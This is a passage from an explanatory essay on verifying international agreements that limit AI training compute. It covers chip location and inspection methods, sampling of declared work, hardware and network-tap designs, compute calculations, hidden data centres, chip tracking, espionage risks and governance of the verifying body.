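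The inspectors then have to locate the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), also published by MIRI, describes a simple way and a more technical one. Inspectors can visit the data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Alternatively, each chip can answer signals from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within two milliseconds of the server's signal must come from less than 300 kilometres away. The chip proves its identity with a secret digital key. If someone extracts the key, a computer near the server can use it to answer for a chip on another continent.

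The inspectors then add up the declared work and compare it with the most the chips could have done, which they might estimate from electricity use. The company has to show that the unexplained chip time was not enough for a violation.

The declared work may itself be false, so the inspectors choose some of it at random and run it again. If the company claims that it trained a small medical model, the same code and data should produce the same intermediate results. The chance of catching a false record is

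chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)^k

where f is the share of records that are false and k is the number checked. If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one, however many records there are. If only one in a million is false, the same number of checks has a 0.3% chance.

An accurate record can still describe a forbidden activity, so the inspectors have to test whether the declared model can help with biological weapons, and confirm that it is the same model the company trained and uses. Baker and colleagues note that testing the company's public chatbot would miss models the company uses only internally, and that a dishonest company might recognise the test and change how its chatbot answers.

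The company will not cooperate if inspection exposes its weights. It can hand over hashes, which are short codes that a computer calculates from data. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct the data from a good hash, but any change to the data produces a different hash. If the inspectors later challenge a record, the company must produce data that match the hash it handed over earlier. The inspectors' software can then examine the data inside a computer that both sides have secured, and release only a pass or a fail.

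Finally, the parties have to respond to what the inspectors find. If the evidence is ambiguous, Baker and colleagues suggest asking for an explanation, then investigating more closely, and then demanding a temporary pause or imposing a partial penalty. After a serious breach, other countries could stop complying themselves, impose sanctions or export controls, or even attack the data centre. These responses hurt everyone, so they work best if the threat alone deters cheating. The parties also have to decide whether a government was behind a company's violation. One sign is whether that government reported it, since it should usually find out before foreign inspectors do.

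A government that wants to cheat will look for the weakest part of the verification system. If inspectors have a 90% chance of catching false records but only a 20% chance of finding a secret data centre, the government will build one, and better record checks would then barely improve the chance of catching it.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification to avoid depending on one method, drawing on the literature and 18 expert interviews. Each layer, if complete, could provide separate evidence about declared work, undeclared work and hidden chips.

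| Layer | How it works | Readiness and main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chip runs only approved system software and records its activity for confidential analysis | Some features are common, but current versions are probably open to hacking; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices copy data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Could fit existing chips, but needs development; the strongest versions need new hardware beside the chip |
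| Analog sensors | Meters estimate the chips' total work, and trusted computers repeat samples of it | Could fit existing chips, but important technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Could start soon; depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could start soon; some people lie well |
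| National intelligence | Governments use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Exists already; other countries cannot easily check the findings |

If three verification layers each have a 50% chance of revealing a violation and their failures are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one reveals it. The real figure would probably be lower, because some failures share a cause. For example, a state that frightens its engineers into silence weakens both whistleblowing and interviews.

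The chance that someone reports a secret project depends heavily on how many people know about it. If 300 people know and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year is 95%. With ten people, it is about 10%. If the state picks 300 very loyal people, each with a 0.1% chance of reporting, the chance is 26%. Whistleblowers are therefore a better safeguard against a huge industrial project than against a small team, and automated AI research could shrink the teams.

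### What is ready, and what is still a design

Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors could start counting chips immediately, but most other mechanisms need years of research first. Physical access can often make up for missing technology. For example, inspectors who can walk through a data centre do not need its chips to report their location.

One mechanism that Scher and Thiergart favour is limiting the connections between groups of chips. Computers that train a model together usually exchange huge amounts of data, while a chatbot's answers take up very little. A data centre might let 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but give the group only a slow link to everything else. The group could then serve customers but not efficiently join a large training run. This would need only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see any code.

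Another proposal, the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (FlexHEG), would place a secure processor next to the AI chip. The processor would save samples of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared work and control which other chips the AI chip can contact. A protective case could destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

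Treaties especially need meters inside chips that count operations, mathematical proofs of how a developer trained a model, and hardware off-switches. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) places all three at the research stage. The mechanisms closer to use mostly help with monitoring or administrative enforcement.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) sets out one of the more detailed designs. A device on every cable between a data centre's AI chips and the outside world would calculate hashes of the data passing through, so that inspectors could later demand the originals. The device would also rewrite spare fields in each packet and remove patterns in the timing, to stop the company from hiding messages in the traffic. Optical splitters would let the company see everything the inspectors receive.

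The device is meant to stop the results of a secret training run from leaving the data centre, not to prevent the run itself. Guards would still have to make sure that nobody carried the results out on a disk. The researchers estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. That is cheap for a treaty, but they have only described a design and have not tested a device. Other researchers would still have to find a way to repeat a model's work exactly, because the same input does not always produce the same output.

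In at least one relevant trial, Britain's AISI, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined piloted confidential safety tests, in which chip security features let people test a model without seeing its weights, as Baker and colleagues recount. The partners were willing, so the pilot is little evidence of how the technology would stand up to a government determined to cheat. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), countries could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. An agreement signed in 2027 would probably have to begin with inspectors, cameras and whistleblowers.

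### A month of work on 10,000 chips

A rough calculation shows how precise the checks would have to be. Take 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of an H100, and assume that they run at 40% of that speed for 30 days:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.592 million seconds ≈ 1.04 × 10^25 operations

If the inspectors can account for 95% of this work, the missing 5% is about 5 × 10^23 operations a month. A 5% gap is close to the 6% error that Dean and Larsen think strong auditing could achieve. Under a limit of 10^25 operations, a company would need more than 19 months of missing work to train one forbidden model. Under MIRI's limit of 10^24, it would need less than two months.

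Now compare a fraudster who adapts an open-weight model to write scam messages. The usual estimate for training is six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a short piece of text. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 100 million tokens of examples, that gives

6 × 8 billion × 100 million = 4.8 × 10^18 operations

One of the same chips could finish this in about three hours and 20 minutes.

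| Work | Operations |
|---|---|
| 10,000 chips for 30 days | 1.04 × 10^25 |
| MIRI's limit for banned training | 10^24 |
| The 5% that inspectors cannot account for | 5 × 10^23 |
| MIRI's limit for monitored training | 10^22 |
| Adapting the 8-billion-parameter model | 4.8 × 10^18 |

The missing 5% would be enough to adapt more than 100,000 such models. All 10,000 chips together could adapt one in just over a second. More accurate meters would not help much, because the fraudster does not need to use a monitored data centre.

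Even MIRI's rule about small groups of chips would not cover the fraudster, who could adapt the model in under 13 minutes on 16 H100s that nobody would have to declare. Those chips would need almost five years to reach 10^24 operations, so the rule makes sense as a way to prevent large training runs. But they could pass 10^22 in about 18 days, so the coalition would need other evidence to detect some of the training it wants to monitor.

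Baker and colleagues deliberately leave small-scale computing out of most of their verification plan. They define large-scale use as thousands of high-end chips running for several months. An agreement verified this way could limit who develops a new frontier capability, and perhaps delay its first appearance. The verification could not detect someone tuning a small model for phishing, cloning a voice or fabricating a sexual image.

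Verification could still affect such misuse indirectly. Small models are often trained on the outputs of larger ones, and every open-weight model starts with a developer. Countries could keep some capabilities out of public hands for longer by verifying that developers test large models before publishing them, but this would not affect models that people have already downloaded.

### Hidden data centres

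Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think inspectors could watch known sites and track new chips even if an agreement's limits fell to cover much smaller groups of chips. Finding hidden chips that already exist would become unmanageable first, because small sites look like ordinary buildings and there are far more buildings to search.

Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough to run about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The 10,000 chips in the example are therefore about the most a government could hope to hide from satellites. A secret site with 5,000 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in less than six days.

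Chip ownership records help, but they have gaps. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributed about 1.1 million to China without naming the owners. The remaining 3.4 million or so belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Most of these chips are probably in ordinary commercial use. But even if inspectors traced 99.9% of all chips, about 20,000 would be untraced, enough for several secret sites.

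Epoch AI worked from public information, but governments could do better with sales records, electricity data and informants. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of searching for buildings, partly because a cheater could spread one training run across several small sites. If inspectors tracked every chip from the factory, a hidden stock could not grow, and they would have to search only for chips hidden before the agreement began. Tracking is therefore more valuable the earlier it starts.

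### Spying under cover of inspection

A verifier might use its access to steal technology. Governments accepted some exposure in nuclear arms control, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Baker and colleagues consider a data centre's location much less sensitive than the models inside it, because a rival who copies a model's weights has the model too.

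Confidential testing reduces this danger by limiting how much information an inspector receives. One thousand tests that each release only a pass or a fail reveal at most 1,000 bits. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, contains 1.6 trillion bits, so an inspector could not copy it this way. But a valuable training idea might fit into a few sentences, so the company would also need some control over what the inspector can test for.

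Secure computers are the weak point of verification. If inspectors repeat samples of a company's work, its data and perhaps its model weights have to enter the inspectors' equipment. Both sides must then trust that equipment or guard it together, and Baker and colleagues expect current chip security features to be vulnerable to hacking. Until better features exist, a government has to accept either less certain evidence or a greater risk of theft. The United States and China may disagree about that choice, since the country with better models has more to lose from theft.

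### Depending on a few chip makers

Checks inside a chip work only if the verifier trusts the chip's maker. Chinese inspectors would have to believe that an American chip reports its activity accurately, and American inspectors would have to believe the same of a Huawei chip. A supplier could build in a weakness that is very hard to find and impossible to repair after the chip leaves the factory. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that concluded that no single method of checking hardware gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Their own device avoids the problem because it doesn't require both sides to trust the same processor.

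Concentration among chip makers also helps inspectors, who have few factories to watch. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips.

This advantage could disappear if more countries learned to make such chips. Export controls give China a reason to build its own supply chain, and if it did, foreign inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well as data centres. Spreading chip production would make the world less dependent on TSMC but make chips harder to track. A conflict over Taiwan would threaten both the supply of chips and the cooperation that inspections depend on. O'Hanlon ends by urging China and Taiwan to find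 a way to coexist that both can accept.

### Cheaper training

The decline in the compute needed for training is a more serious problem, because better inspection cannot reverse it. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by three quarters each year, then in two years the 5% of work that inspectors cannot account for in the example would be enough to train, in 36 days, a model that matches one requiring 10^25 operations today.

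backslashN reasonably worries that Anthropic's training figures undermine plans that rely on watching large clusters. The 10,000 chips in the example could perform 10^26 operations, Kaplan's upper figure for most of the 2026 Claude models, in less than ten months. A government that knew Anthropic's methods might therefore already be able to train a model near the frontier at a site that satellites could miss. Unless it stole those methods, it would also need computing power for the experiments behind them, which can take far more than the final run.

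Scher and colleagues would deal with this by restricting research into better algorithms. Their agreement could then last much longer, but inspectors would have to monitor what researchers study as well as what machines do, and no meter can detect an idea shared in conversation.

Baker and colleagues think people can use verification to oversee the frontier, and so understand new capabilities and use them for defence before they spread. They do not expect it to keep a given capability scarce forever. Their view is close to Toner's case for using the adaptation buffer.

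### Who controls the verifier?

A body that knows where all the large groups of chips are and what they do would have great power. If it could also switch them off, it could stop a dangerous training run, but it could also shut down a hospital's AI or punish a country in an unrelated dispute. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026 after an order from one government that affected two versions of one model, whereas an international off-switch could affect every model in a country.

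The agreement could separate inspection from punishment. The International Atomic Energy Agency looks for violations but mostly leaves enforcement to governments. Baker and colleagues also suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of a verification system for enforcement. That protects countries from a hostile verifier, but if every party has a veto, the country that broke the rules can block the response. Requiring four votes out of five would prevent a violator from blocking enforcement alone, although four allies could still act together against the fifth country.

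MIRI's agreement would give much of the power to an executive council that starts with only the United States and China. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council can act quickly and reflects who leads in AI. They admit that the agreement creates some risk of authoritarian control, but think the current race creates more. Other countries would have little protection if the two members agreed to use their position against them.

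To catch somebody spending three hours adapting a phishing model, inspectors would have to monitor single chips in private hands, and they could use the same access to watch journalists and political opponents. Limiting inspection to very large data centres would reduce this danger. Baker and colleagues' threshold of thousands of chips would exempt universities, small companies and homes, whereas MIRI's limit of 16 chips would bring many laboratories under supervision.
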